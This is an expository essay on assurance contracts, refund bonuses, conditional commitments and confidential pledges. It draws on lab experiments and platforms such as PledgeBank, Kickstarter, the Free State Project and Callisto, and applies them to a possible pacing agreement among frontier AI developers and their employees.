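Requiring every signature gives each person a veto. Suppose nine of the ten people value the project at 15 and the tenth values it at 8. The nine sign because signing is their dominant strategy, but the tenth refuses because he would lose 2 by completing the contract. The project fails even though it is worth 143 to the group and costs 80, and the organizer owes 9 in bonuses. Among frontier developers, the holdout would be a company that thinks it can win the race and worries less than the others about the danger.

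A threshold of nine would solve this problem if everyone knew who the holdout was, because each of the other nine signatures would be essential. If they don't know, each person has some reason to hope that someone else will sign instead. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires fairly detailed knowledge of who wants the project and how much.

Tabarrok thinks his basic model can fairly be criticized for assuming this knowledge, and he also analyzes a version in which each person's valuation is private. In one example, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the project costs nothing to provide. The organizer profits most by requiring signatures from about half the people, and the contract then succeeds only half the time, even though the project is certain to be worth providing.

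Such a contract may also raise only small sums. Tabarrok wrote that in this example the expected profit grows in proportion to the number of people. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it grows only with the square root of that number, and Tabarrok's own profit formula supports this. With 100 people, the project is worth 50 in total on average, and the formula gives an expected profit of about 2. With 10,000 people, the project is worth 5,000 and the profit is about 20. The organizer can charge people only to the extent that they think their own signature might be decisive, and in a large crowd it rarely is. Frontier developers are few, so each could reasonably think its signature decisive, but their valuations are harder to estimate than those of people buying a share in a bridge.

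### What happened in the laboratory

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker studied the refund on its own in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989). Members of small groups divided tokens between a private account and a group account. The group account paid out only if contributions reached a minimum, and paid more as contributions rose beyond that. When contributions fell short, some groups got their tokens back and others lost them. The difference between the two kinds of group indicates how much the fear of wasting tokens discouraged people from contributing. The refund helped, but some members still tried to contribute less than their share and let others make up the difference.

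Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, tested a refund bonus proportional to the amount each person pledged. This version suits projects that need a sum of money rather than a fixed number of signatures. If pledges are far below the target, anyone can earn a larger bonus by pledging more, so a low total is not stable. In theory, as long as the bonuses together do not exceed the net value of the project, the group always funds it and nobody collects a bonus. Subjects pledged without seeing the running total, and the experimenters varied the size of the bonus, the size of the group and what people knew. Subjects responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicted. Cason and Zubrickas found that the systematic departures from the theory fit a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

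The largest of these experiments resembles a crowdfunding site. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, studied 280 students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars within two minutes, and two projects were always open at once. Each student privately learned what a project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. Students could see the total rise and pledge as often as they liked, but they could not withdraw a pledge. If the total reached 300, everyone in the group received what the project was worth to them, including those who had pledged nothing. Every project was worth funding, since even the least valuable was worth 469 in total to its group.

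| Refund bonus | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of pledges made at any time | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The bonuses also reduced free-riding. In failed campaigns, about 22% of students pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with about 8% when there was one. A 10% bonus did less well than a 20% bonus. Cason and colleagues calculate that the additional successful campaigns would raise enough money to cover the bonuses paid on failed ones.

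Campaigns with bonuses failed for a different reason from those without. Without a bonus, contributions usually stayed low if a campaign started slowly. When the bonus applied throughout, 206 of the 220 campaigns reached a point where one student would have gained by paying the entire remaining sum. At least 73 of those campaigns still failed. Students waited for someone else to pay, and time ran out. The same could happen among developers if all wanted an agreement but each hoped that another would accept the most burdensome terms.

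The bonus for early pledges reduced this waiting. Campaigns with the bonus had raised an average of 234 of the 300 after one minute, compared with about 165 under either alternative. Students also kept pledging after the bonus expired. This is somewhat surprising, because the basic theory predicts that timing should not affect success when early pledges are refunded if the campaign fails. Cason and colleagues think people treat early pledges as a sign of whether others intend to cooperate.

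Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that investors can also take the offer of a bonus as evidence of a strong project, because an organizer whose project is likely to succeed is less likely to have to pay it. Their experiment supports this. By the same reasoning, someone who offered to pay developers if a pacing agreement failed to attract enough signatures would show confidence that it would succeed.

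In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok writes of these tests that "they work!" The contracts do increase cooperation in the laboratory, but even the best version in the 2021 experiment failed a third of the time on projects that were always worthwhile. The students were playing for about $26 each, and software collected their pledges, whereas the signers of a pacing agreement would have to carry out theirs themselves.

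### When each signer has a different condition

All these contracts use one threshold for everyone, but developers would probably want different terms. One company might care only about its closest rival, while another might refuse to slow down unless every frontier developer did. Suppose that five developers submit the following conditions.

| Developer | Will slow down if |
|---|---|
| A | at least one other does |
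| B | at least two others do |
| C | A and B both do |
| D | all four others do |
| E | never |

A simple method finds the largest group whose conditions can all be met together. It starts with everyone on the list and removes anyone whose condition is unmet, repeating until nobody else has to go. E refuses outright, so E goes first. D needs all four others, so D goes next. The remaining conditions are met, since A needs one other developer, B needs two, and C needs A and B. The agreement therefore takes effect for A, B and C.

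The method has to start by assuming that all five developers slow down. If they began with nobody slowing down and each waited until its own condition was met, none would ever slow down, because A would be waiting for one other developer, B for two others, and C for both A and B. But if A, B and C slow down together, all three conditions are met. A matching service could use the same method to end a standoff between two developers that are each waiting for the other.

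The method works only if more participation can never make a condition harder to satisfy. Suppose A, B and C would all be satisfied if the three of them signed. All three start on the list, and the presence of other developers can't make their conditions fail. None of the three can be the first of them to be struck out, because the other two are still on the list at that point. All three therefore stay on the list. The same is true of any group whose members would be satisfied with each other, so the final list contains every such group, regardless of the order in which the organizer strikes out names.

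This reasoning fails if a developer's condition can exclude someone. Suppose A will slow down if B does, but only if D stays out, perhaps because A does not want D's inspectors in its offices. B and D will each slow down if A does. The method starts with all three on the list and removes A because D is there. It then removes B and D because each needed A, and ends with nobody, even though A and B could have slowed down together without D. If developers could set conditions like A's, the organizer would have to search through possible groups and might find several in which every member's condition was met, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

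Individual conditions also affect who can free-ride. If A in the first example refused to sign, hoping that B and C would slow down without it, B would have only one partner left and would drop out, and C would follow. B's demand for two partners therefore gives A a reason to sign. But if A demanded three partners instead of one, the agreement would fail for everybody. Each developer does best to demand enough partners to make its rivals' signatures necessary, but no more than those rivals will accept.

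Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested a simple version of this method in which conditions could refer only to the number of participants. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, reports the design and figures in detail. In the experiment, 195 people played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, each person could keep or invest 10 points, and each investment gave all five members 6 points. An investor therefore lost 4 points but created 30 points for the group.

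In some groups, each member chose whether to invest. In the others, each member either stated how many other investors they required, from none to four, or refused to invest. A computer then chose the largest set of investors that satisfied everyone's conditions. The table gives the share of people who invested over the last ten rounds. In the groups with private valuations, each person had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from investments, and the figures cover only those who did gain.

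| What people knew | Simple choice | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's valuations | 60% | 93% |
| Only their own | 53% | 81% |

Investment fell over time in the groups with the simple choice, as it usually does in such experiments. It did not decline significantly with conditional offers, and it rose when everyone knew the valuations. In the last four rounds of those sessions, at least four of the five people in every group invested. When valuations were private, cooperation dropped sharply at the very end. Some people refused to invest in a group that had been cooperating, presumably hoping to free ride, and the other members' conditions then failed.

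The payoffs explain why one person could keep free riding but two usually could not. If three people invest, the two who refuse get 28 points each (10 + 18). Full participation gives everyone 30, so each of the two can safely offer to invest if all four others do. Once both have made that offer, the computer selects all five. A lone free rider gets 34 points, though, and has no reason to join for 30. The four investors accept this because they get 24 each, compared with 10 if nobody invested.

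Conditional offers therefore reduced free-riding but did not eliminate it. A pacing agreement with four members and one holdout might be stable for the same reason, provided the four still gained from slowing while the fifth raced. But the five participants in the experiment were equally important to the result. If one developer's refusal made everyone else's restraint pointless, requiring a certain number of signatories would not be enough, and the others would have to name that developer in their conditions, as C names A and B.

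Members can also offer a specific contribution on the condition that the group's total reaches a certain level. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) tested such offers in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. When people knew each other's valuations of the public good, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that nobody could have been made better off without making someone else worse off. A developer could use the same format to offer a three-month delay if the others together offered at least nine months.

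### How much conditional commitments could achieve

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that players can reach a wide range of outcomes if they have a sufficiently rich set of voluntary conditional commitments to choose from. For any game in which two players each have a finite number of options, such a set can support every combination of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, so neither player would gain by choosing a different commitment. The name refers to a well-known result about repeated games, where the threat of future punishment can support the same range of outcomes. With conditional commitments, the players need to meet only once.

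Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward a tough one. If both hire flexible lawyers, they settle peacefully. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would gain nothing, because the other side's lawyer would turn aggressive too.

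This works because each lawyer responds to the kind of lawyer on the other side, not to what that lawyer eventually does. Commitments that respond directly to each other's results can be contradictory. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. A developer could avoid this problem by making its commitment depend on whether its rival has signed a specified text, with both texts stating exactly what each company must then do.

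The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but gives little guidance on which will happen. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, each company can secure a payoff of 1 by racing. The theorem covers both mutual racing and mutual slowing, which gives each developer 3. It also covers an agreement to toss a coin between both slowing and only the second developer slowing, which gives the first 3.5 on average and the second 1.5. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that so many equilibria create a serious coordination problem, and suggest that the parties could talk beforehand and agree on one contract to sign. In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable procedure for making commitments can always produce an efficient outcome.

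The theorem also assumes that each commitment can respond to the other with complete accuracy. Kalai and colleagues leave open how much players can achieve when they can only partly observe each other's commitments, and who would create those commitments. They extend the result to more than two players by assuming that the other players can coordinate to punish anyone who deviates.

Developers also have private information, such as how close they are to a major advance. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), conditional commitments between players with private information can support only outcomes in which no player gains by acting as though its information were different, which can rule out the most efficient outcomes. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* presents cases in which players can do better if they can also reveal what they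 know on condition that the other side does something in return. For example, two developers might agree to disclose their test results to each other only if both had signed a slowdown agreement.

### When the contribution is months of restraint

A crowdfunding organizer can hold money until the deadline and return it if the campaign fails, but no one can give a developer back the progress lost in three months of slower work. The closest substitute is to have developers sign first and slow down only after enough have signed. A signer then loses almost nothing if the agreement never takes effect, so a small bonus could make signing attractive. Tabarrok notes that if agreeing itself has a cost, the bonus must exceed it. If developers had to slow down as soon as they signed, the bonus would have to cover their losses while they waited for others to sign, which could be a very large sum for a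 frontier developer.

Suppose developers A, B and C sign a contract to slow down for a year, and C openly withdraws after three months. The contract can release A and B from the remaining nine months, but they cannot recover the first three. Even if all three comply for the full year, they lose ground to D and E, which did not sign. A developer should therefore base its threshold on how much progress companies outside the agreement could make while it lasts, as well as on how many have signed.

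Restraint also gives each signer repeated opportunities to cheat. In the ten-person example, a signer pays 10 once, and the organizer can see whether the money arrived. A developer that signs a pacing agreement must decide every month whether to keep complying. Signing can be the best choice even for a developer that plans to cheat, and a bonus paid when too few developers sign does nothing to stop a signer from cheating later. The agreement would still need verification and a penalty for breach.

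Early contributions have a different effect when they are not refundable. Cason and colleagues cite fundraising models in which money already paid brings the project closer to completion and so makes the next contribution more worthwhile. Restraint probably does not accumulate in this way. A fund to build a bridge that has raised half its target needs only the other half, but if one developer slows alone for a month, that may not reduce how long the others need to slow afterward.

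Shorter terms would limit what a developer could lose if another broke the agreement. A, B and C could renew their agreement every month, after each had verified that the others complied in the previous month. If C broke the agreement and the others discovered it at once, A and B would have held back for about one month while C did not. If the breach took three months to discover, monthly renewal would help little, because A and B would already have renewed twice while C was racing. The term of each commitment therefore has to reflect how quickly the parties can detect a breach.

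## Public platforms for collective action and their record

Since 2005, several websites have offered assurance contracts to the public. In the laboratory experiments, software collected whatever people had pledged, but many of the websites relied on signers to keep their word once a campaign had succeeded. Their record therefore shows how often signers act on their pledges.

### PledgeBank

mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for civic life, launched PledgeBank in June 2005 and closed it in 2015. Users promised to do something if a certain number of other people promised too, such as writing to a local councillor if five neighbors did the same. The purpose, according to mySociety's *The story of Pledgebank* (2015), was to get people past "the fear of acting alone". The charity considers the founding of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, to be probably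 the site's biggest success. More than 1,000 people gave money to start it. Football fans used the site to raise over £20,000 for a new striker, and 15 people talked earnestly with someone whose views they despised.

Most pledges made on PledgeBank in its first year failed. mySociety's *PledgeBank turns 1* (2006) counts 1,863 pledges, of which 295 had succeeded, 1,272 had failed and 296 were still open. Of the finished pledges, 19% succeeded. Organizers chose their own targets, so the rate depends partly on how ambitious those targets were. mySociety saw some benefit in the high failure rate, because reaching a target was a real achievement and put pressure on signers to act.

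A pledge counted as a "success" if enough people signed it, whether or not they followed through. The only formal check in the first year was to ask organizers of money pledges how much of the expected cash they had received. Their answers ranged from half to about double the expected amount and averaged 70–80%. mySociety had no comparable figure for promises of action, although it hoped to start asking signers whether they had acted.

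Francis Irving, who helped build PledgeBank, tried to explain its failure in two blog posts, *Part 1* (2012) and *Part 2* (2012). The team had largely stopped improving the site by mid-2007. It refused to handle money, even though some of the site's most successful pledges involved money, and Irving now thinks the technical reasons the team gave were excuses. The team also assumed that achieving the shared goal would be enough of a reward. People could use PledgeBank for almost anything, which made it hard to explain what it was for.

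Somerville (2024), in *Discontinued civic tech conference*, also blames weak marketing and adds that the pledges with lasting effects tended to be those that gave signers something in return. The site took no share of the money it helped raise. It depended on mySociety's general funds, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2021), and mySociety closed the site when it decided to focus on fewer services.

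### From The Point to Groupon

Andrew Mason launched The Point in Chicago in November 2007. Like PledgeBank, it let anyone ask others to give money or take action together once enough people had agreed. The Next Web (2010) lists campaigns to build a $10 billion winter dome over Chicago, to buy the Chicago Cubs baseball team and to make Election Day a national holiday. All three failed, but 80 people who wanted a discount on *The Economist* got one. The Week's *The Groupon phenomenon* describes another campaign, in which 1,000 people offered money to fight AIDS in Africa if the singer Bono, who had not agreed to anything, retired from public life.

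The Point had no good way of making money, and one of its backers kept pressing Mason to find one. In November 2008, Mason started Groupon as a side project that applied the same technology to group discounts. For example, a restaurant would offer a $40 meal for $20 if a minimum number of people bought the voucher. Two months later, the company was working only on Groupon.

Groupon's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2011) reports that quarterly revenue grew from $3.3 million in mid-2009 to $644.7 million in early 2011, when the company had over 3,500 sales representatives recruiting merchants. In one quarter of 2010, it spent $18 million on online marketing to find North American subscribers and earned $61.7 million in gross profit from them over the following year or so. Groupon could afford this because it reportedly kept about half of what customers paid. It is still in business and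 had 16.2 million active customers at the end of March (Groupon, 2026).

### Kickstarter and EnsureDone

Kickstarter opened in 2009 and still operates. Someone who wants to make a film or a game sets a funding goal and a deadline, and the site charges backers only if their pledges reach the goal by the deadline. Kickstarter keeps 5% of the money from successful campaigns. Backers usually receive a reward, such as a copy of the film. One of the founders told Irving they had known from the start that they needed rewards to "avoid donor fatigue".

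About 40% of Kickstarter campaigns reached their goals as of 2018, according to ioby's *Why do crowdfunding campaigns fail?* (2018). ioby, a rival platform that has since closed, claimed a success rate of 80% for itself and gave 12% for Indiegogo, another competitor. These rates are hard to compare because Indiegogo let many organizers keep what they raised even if they fell short, so missing the goal there did not necessarily end a project.

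The refund protects Kickstarter's backers only until the campaign reaches its goal. After that, they have paid and must wait for the creator to deliver. In a 2014 paper on design and technology projects, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, found that over three-quarters delivered late, although few had failed outright. In a larger survey of backers, run with Kickstarter's cooperation and published in 2015, he found that about 9% of funded projects never delivered their rewards.

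EnsureDone offered the public dominant assurance contracts, which pay backers a bonus on top of their refund if a campaign fails. Its campaigns seem to have no published record that could be compared with the 620 campaigns in the largest laboratory experiment, so the evidence that bonuses work still comes mainly from students playing for small sums. Outside the laboratory, someone must also put up the bonus money before knowing whether a campaign will succeed, which an ordinary Kickstarter organizer does not have to do.

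### CollAction

Two friends had the idea for CollAction, a later site where people promise to act, in the mid-2010s. One of them, who signs as Ron, tells its story in *CollAction history and lessons learned*, written about five years later. The founders did not know about PledgeBank when they started, and they ran into many of the same problems.

Their first campaigns asked people to switch to a more ethical bank or to give up meat for a month, with targets of 50 and 100 participants. They later concentrated on the Slow Fashion Season, a larger campaign that asked people to buy fewer clothes. About 30,000 people had made commitments through the site by the time Ron wrote.

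Ron does not know how many of the signers acted, and he says CollAction had not sufficiently solved the problem of turning commitments into action. The site clearly told people to sign only if they meant to take part. He also considered asking for a deposit, refundable once they had acted. He expected any such measure to raise the share of signers who acted but reduce the number who signed.

Money was a constant difficulty. Foundations usually wanted to fund work on one particular problem, and CollAction offered a method for many. Investors wanted more proof that the business could work. One municipality bought the software but never used it, and donations brought in a few thousand euros. The founders could have earned referral fees by sending participants to green energy suppliers or banks, but they worried that people would see the site as a marketing machine. By the time of the retrospective,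 most of the team had moved on to the fashion campaign, and Ron was looking for other people to take over the platform. (Spartacus, a newer platform that hides signers' names until a campaign succeeds, has likewise depended on grants and its founder's savings, according to its page on the funding site Manifund.)

### Whether the threshold brought people in

In theory, people sign an assurance contract to avoid the risk of acting alone. CollAction occasionally surveyed participants about their motives, and a substantial share said they had joined because others would act too. Some had already been planning to do the same thing and had finally found the inspiration, and some thought it would be more fun in a group. Ron gives no percentages, and the surveys could not reach people who had decided against signing. Still, the surveys show that a full list of signatures can include many people for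 whom the threshold made no difference.

The kind of action probably explains much of this. Someone who gives up meat for a month achieves about as much whether or not 99 others do the same. Ron similarly says that an ideal campaign would solve a problem he could not solve by changing only his own behavior, and that many of the campaigns people started were not like this.

Groupon's thresholds were mostly too low to matter. Byers, Potamias and colleagues (2011), in *A Month in the Life of Groupon*, monitored deals in 20 cities in early 2011. The minimum number of buyers averaged about 20% of eventual sales, and only 2% of deals with a minimum missed it. Deals that reached it did so, on average, just after 8 a.m. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Attention and the Dynamics of Group Deals*, found that 7% of deals missed the minimum that spring, but the average deal needed only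 22 buyers and attracted 373. Groupon's competitor LivingSocial had no minimum, and its deals sold faster than Groupon's in the first few hours.

There is some evidence on the other side. In *Threshold Effects in Online Group Buying*, Ye and colleagues found a surge of purchases around the time Groupon deals reached their minimum number of buyers, in every product category and all 86 markets studied. They suggest that people hesitated beforehand because they didn't know whether the deal would go ahead or whether others thought it was good. So the threshold affected when people bought, and perhaps how many did, but Groupon also grew for the simpler reason that it offered large discounts, such as half-price meals.

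These results do not contradict the experiments with conditional offers. In those experiments, people who invested alone lost money, whereas people who buy a voucher or eat less meat do not lose money if nobody else joins them. A threshold probably matters most when acting alone leaves the actor worse off, as it would an AI developer.

### The Free State Project

Moving to another state is costly and achieves little politically if nobody else moves. The political scientist Jason Sorens started the Free State Project in 2001 to gather 20,000 people who wanted less government in one American state small enough for them to influence its politics. Signers promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian group targets New Hampshire* (2003) reports that the first 5,000 members chose New Hampshire by vote and that the leaders hoped to reach 20,000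 members by 2005.

Recruitment was much slower, and the project still had only 8,000 signatures in 2008, Sorens told The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016). By then the organizers had changed their approach with a campaign, described in Reason's *Free State Update*, to find 1,000 people who would move within two years whether or not the project ever reached 20,000. Finding them took almost a year. PledgeBank apparently hosted this pledge, since mySociety lists 1,000 people who pledged to move to New Hampshire among its successes.

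The project was designed so that nobody would have to go first, but early movers helped it grow. Sorens says they gave it new energy because they achieved things it could advertise, including the election of one of them to the state legislature.

The Free State Project announced its 20,000th signature in February 2016. It said at the time that almost 2,000 participants, about 10% of signers, had already moved. All of them had moved before their pledge required them to. Sorens also mentioned 2,500 "friends" of the project who already lived in New Hampshire, but they were not among the signers.

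It is uncertain how many of the remaining 18,000 signers kept their promise. SentinelSource, the website of a New Hampshire newspaper, reports 5,223 arrivals and links this number to the 2016 announcement, which conflicts with the project's figure of almost 2,000. The higher count may be from a later date, or it may include people who never signed. If it is from a later date and every mover was a signer, about 3,200 people moved after the threshold was reached, or 18% of those who had not yet gone. The newspaper also says that there is no precise tally and that the number of migrants fell short of the target. Both counts seem to come from the project, so there is no independent figure to check them against, but even the higher one means that about three-quarters of the signers had not moved.

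Several features of the pledge made this likely. Signing was free, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Some people had signed more than 12 years before the threshold was reached, and their jobs and families may have changed a great deal since. The project's president also said a significant number of people had signed in the last few months, after the project used social media targeting to reach a wider audience. People recruited this way to reach the threshold may have been less committed than the earliest signers. After the announcement, the organizers planned to put more resources into getting signers to move, according to FSP Movers' *Trigger The Move*.

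### Why some promises were kept more often

Some promises without a threshold also go unkept. Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, about 40% of people who said they were members reported donations inconsistent with their pledge.

| Promise | Who had to act | How much of it people kept |
|---|---|---|
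| PledgeBank, money pledges | Each signer, by paying the organizer | 70–80% of the expected money, as organizers reported |
| Kickstarter, rewards | The creator, after receiving the money | About 91% of projects delivered, many of them late |
| Giving What We Can | Each member, by donating every year | About 60% of members, by their own reports |
| Free State Project | Each signer, by moving house | About 10% of signers when the threshold was met; perhaps 26% later |

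The figures measure different things in different groups of people, so small differences between them mean little. But the Free State Project asked for by far the most demanding act, often years after people had signed, and it has the lowest rate. The Giving What We Can figure indicates that promises to give money weren't reliably kept either. Kickstarter avoids this problem with backers by charging their cards as soon as a campaign succeeds, so they don't have to decide again whether to contribute.

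Collecting money also made it easier to fund the service. Groupon and Kickstarter could take a share of every payment, which gave them an income and a reason to attract more users. PledgeBank and CollAction had to find their money elsewhere. This difference in funding may have mattered more than the quality of the idea, since The Point and Groupon used the same technology but only Groupon grew into a large business.

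### What applies to a few companies

Many of these difficulties arise only when organizing large groups of strangers. PledgeBank and CollAction had to explain an unfamiliar idea, find people who might be interested and keep their attention. Frontier developers are few, and their leaders already know one another. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of two rival companies replied publicly. The low success rate of pledges on PledgeBank is therefore weak evidence that a pacing agreement would fail to attract signatures.

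The gap between signing an agreement and carrying it out is much more relevant. Like a Kickstarter creator, a developer in a pacing agreement would have to do what it promised over many months after the threshold was met. Most of the projects in Mollick's 2014 study were late, even though creators have a reputation to protect and customers who notice when nothing arrives. Rivals would find it harder to notice that a developer had secretly continued a training run.

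Developers could also tolerate much less failure than a crowd can. The Free State Project achieved some of its aims even though only a tenth of its signers moved. By 2016, according to its president, those who moved had bought more than $30 million of real estate. If only one of four developers slowed down, it would lose ground and the race would continue. Members of a small group can, however, watch one another, whereas nobody was likely to confront any one of the 18,000 signers who stayed home.

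Long waits are risky for companies too, because a developer that signs today might have a different chief executive, investors and position in the race by the time enough rivals join. Groupon's deals lasted a few days, and Kickstarter's campaigns last weeks. An agreement among developers could set a similarly firm deadline, after which the offers lapse and each company must decide again. It should also exclude easy recruits from the count, because a threshold of five signatures would mean little if the fifth came from a company with no prospect of building a frontier model.

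Companies of this size should easily be able to pay for the service, but CollAction's worry about referral fees would still apply. If one developer paid most of the organizer's costs, its rivals might doubt that the organizer would judge compliance impartially.

In a few cases, platforms designed or considered ways for someone other than the signers to carry out a pledge, so that it would not depend on the signers following through. mySociety built a version of PledgeBank for Barnet Council in London, on which residents could ask the council to close their road for a street party if enough of their neighbors agreed. The council could then close the road itself. CollAction considered letting people authorize a change of bank or energy supplier in advance, to take effect automatically when a campaign reached its target. AI developers could arrange for a third party to collect money from them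 automatically, but a slowdown consists mostly of refraining from work, which remains under each company's own control.

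## Confidential pledges and the employees of AI companies

An assurance contract spares its signers from acting alone, but it does not keep their names secret. If an employee pledges to stop work on her company's main product and too few colleagues join her, the pledge never takes effect, yet her manager may already know that she made it.

### Why a pledge may need to stay secret

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would gain 5 from a walkout that goes ahead and lose 2 if her employer learned that she had signed up for one that failed. If pledges are public, she should sign only if she thinks the chance of success is above about 29%. If the organizers reveal names only when the walkout goes ahead, and she thinks the risk of a leak is 5%, she should sign if she thinks the chance of success is above about 2%.

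Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, call this kind of obstacle a first-mover disadvantage. Their remedy, an information escrow, holds a statement in confidence and releases it only when a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a matching statement. Their main example is sexual harassment at a university. A victim deposits a complaint, and the escrow agent forwards it to the authorities only once someone else has complained about the same person. She cannot tell whether her complaint is the first or the one that triggers the release. She also has not seen anyone else's complaint, so investigators have less reason to suspect copying if two accounts agree.

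An escrow can also backfire, because some people who would have complained openly will instead deposit a complaint that is never released. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors harass between one and four students, using inputs based on informal guesses by professors and students. When only 10% of victims would complain openly, adding an escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. When 70% would complain openly, the escrow lowered the chance slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%. Even in the first case, about three-quarters of the deposits were never matched. Requiring three complaints instead of two left 97% unmatched. A company with thousands of employees could use a higher threshold, since each harasser in the simulation had at most four victims.

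Ayres and Unkovic also considered letting each depositor choose her own threshold, much as each developer could set its own condition for slowing down. They decided against it, partly because depositors might not understand why their complaints were still being held after their own thresholds had been reached.

Whether depositors should be able to withdraw their statements is harder to settle. If they can, someone could deposit a false statement to find out whether others had deposited theirs, then withdraw it. Ayres and Unkovic slightly prefer locking deposits for a year or two, while leaving each depositor free to go public alone at any time.

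### How Callisto matches reports

Callisto, an American nonprofit, put the idea into practice for survivors of sexual assault. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Callisto*. A user enters an account of what happened and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media address. Her computer encrypts the report before sending it. Nobody else can read it unless a second user identifies the same person. An outside lawyer can then decrypt both reports and contact each user separately.

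Callisto has to find the match without reading the names. One of its servers turns the perpetrator's identifier, which stays hidden from the server, into a random-looking code. The same identifier always produces the same code. The code determines a straight line on a graph, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a secret key. Each report contains one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines of every slope pass through it, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For example, the line through (2, 13) and (5, 22) crosses the axis at 7, so the key is 7.

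Callisto's staff never hold the keys that open the accounts or reveal the names, even after a match. They can email account holders but cannot link an address to anything its owner has done on the site. After a match, a Callisto lawyer chooses a suitable outside lawyer, seeing only the user's state, the perpetrator's industry and the type of misconduct. These limits are partly a defense against subpoenas, because a court could make Callisto use any key an employee held. The outside lawyers do have keys, but attorney-client privilege protects what users tell them.

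The evidence on Callisto's results is encouraging but thin. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) cite the organization's own figures, in which users of its early, university-hosted version were six times more likely to report an assault and three times more likely to get support. People who seek out such a service may already be more willing to report, and neither figure measures how often the matching worked. Universities were also difficult partners because they put their reputations ahead of supporting survivors. In October 2023 Callisto launched a national version that anyone with a ".edu" email address can use without a university's involvement.

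People have also abused the system. Assailants often enter their own social media details, presumably to learn whether anyone has named them, so the lawyer first checks that each report is genuine. Others have uploaded terabytes of data to run up Callisto's costs, and it no longer accepts attachments. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes an alternative protocol, WhoToo, which would also keep the identity of the accused confidential and make false accusations traceable.

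### Spartacus

Spartacus offers similar secrecy for group action of any kind, although it shows how many people have joined a campaign before it reveals their names. Its founder, Jordan Braunstein, and a programmer known as Tetraspace received $34,000 from the blog Astral Codex Ten's grants program in February 2024 and launched a basic version that June. One of Braunstein's examples is an engineer at an AI company who thinks its next release is dangerous and fears losing his job if he speaks up alone. He could use Spartacus to gather commitments from coworkers before any of them came forward.

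People who tried an early prototype told Braunstein that they would not trust a process that let the administrator see who had joined. Callisto's encryption addresses this worry, but Braunstein wrote that, to his knowledge, neither he nor Tetraspace had the expertise to build on that approach. The project's page on Manifund lists no completed campaign. In his latest update there, Braunstein said he planned to raise more money and relaunch. Spartacus therefore gives little evidence about whether secrecy brings in people who would otherwise stay silent.

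### A pledge for AI researchers

A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a confidential pledge for people who work on AI models. Each signer would agree to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer made the same pledge. Signers could take vacation or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A moratorium on "mirror life" partly inspired the proposal. In that case, synthetic biologists gave up a line of research they had pioneered because they could not rule out catastrophe.

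The plan begins with a survey to find out which version of the pledge, if any, employees would accept. If enough were interested, organizers would build a secure website that checked each signer's employer and kept names confidential until the condition was satisfied. The site would publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A". The post does not set values for N and K, and its author was not in a position to organize the pledge.

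The seven developers on the provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring all seven to reach N protects signers from helping a rival, but it lets the least willing workforce block everyone else. If each company had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. A share of each company's capability staff would also be a better threshold than a fixed number, because a hundred people might be most of the researchers at a small developer and a tiny fraction of those at Google.

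The author argues that the pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. A large count would show that many researchers were willing to bear a personal cost, which is stronger evidence of concern than an open letter. A small count would suggest that governments cannot leave restraint to the industry, though it might mean only that people distrusted the website.

### What the organizers would have to solve

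Employees could prove where they work by answering a message sent to their work email address, but their employer may see that message. According to the proposal, no method of checking a work address is free of risk. An outside lawyer could instead examine a pay slip or contract without involving the employer, but people would have to trust the lawyer. Cryptography might also help, because many mail servers add a digital signature to the messages they send. An employee could in principle prove that she holds a recent message from her employer without revealing its contents or her name, though this would not show that she works on AI capabilities.

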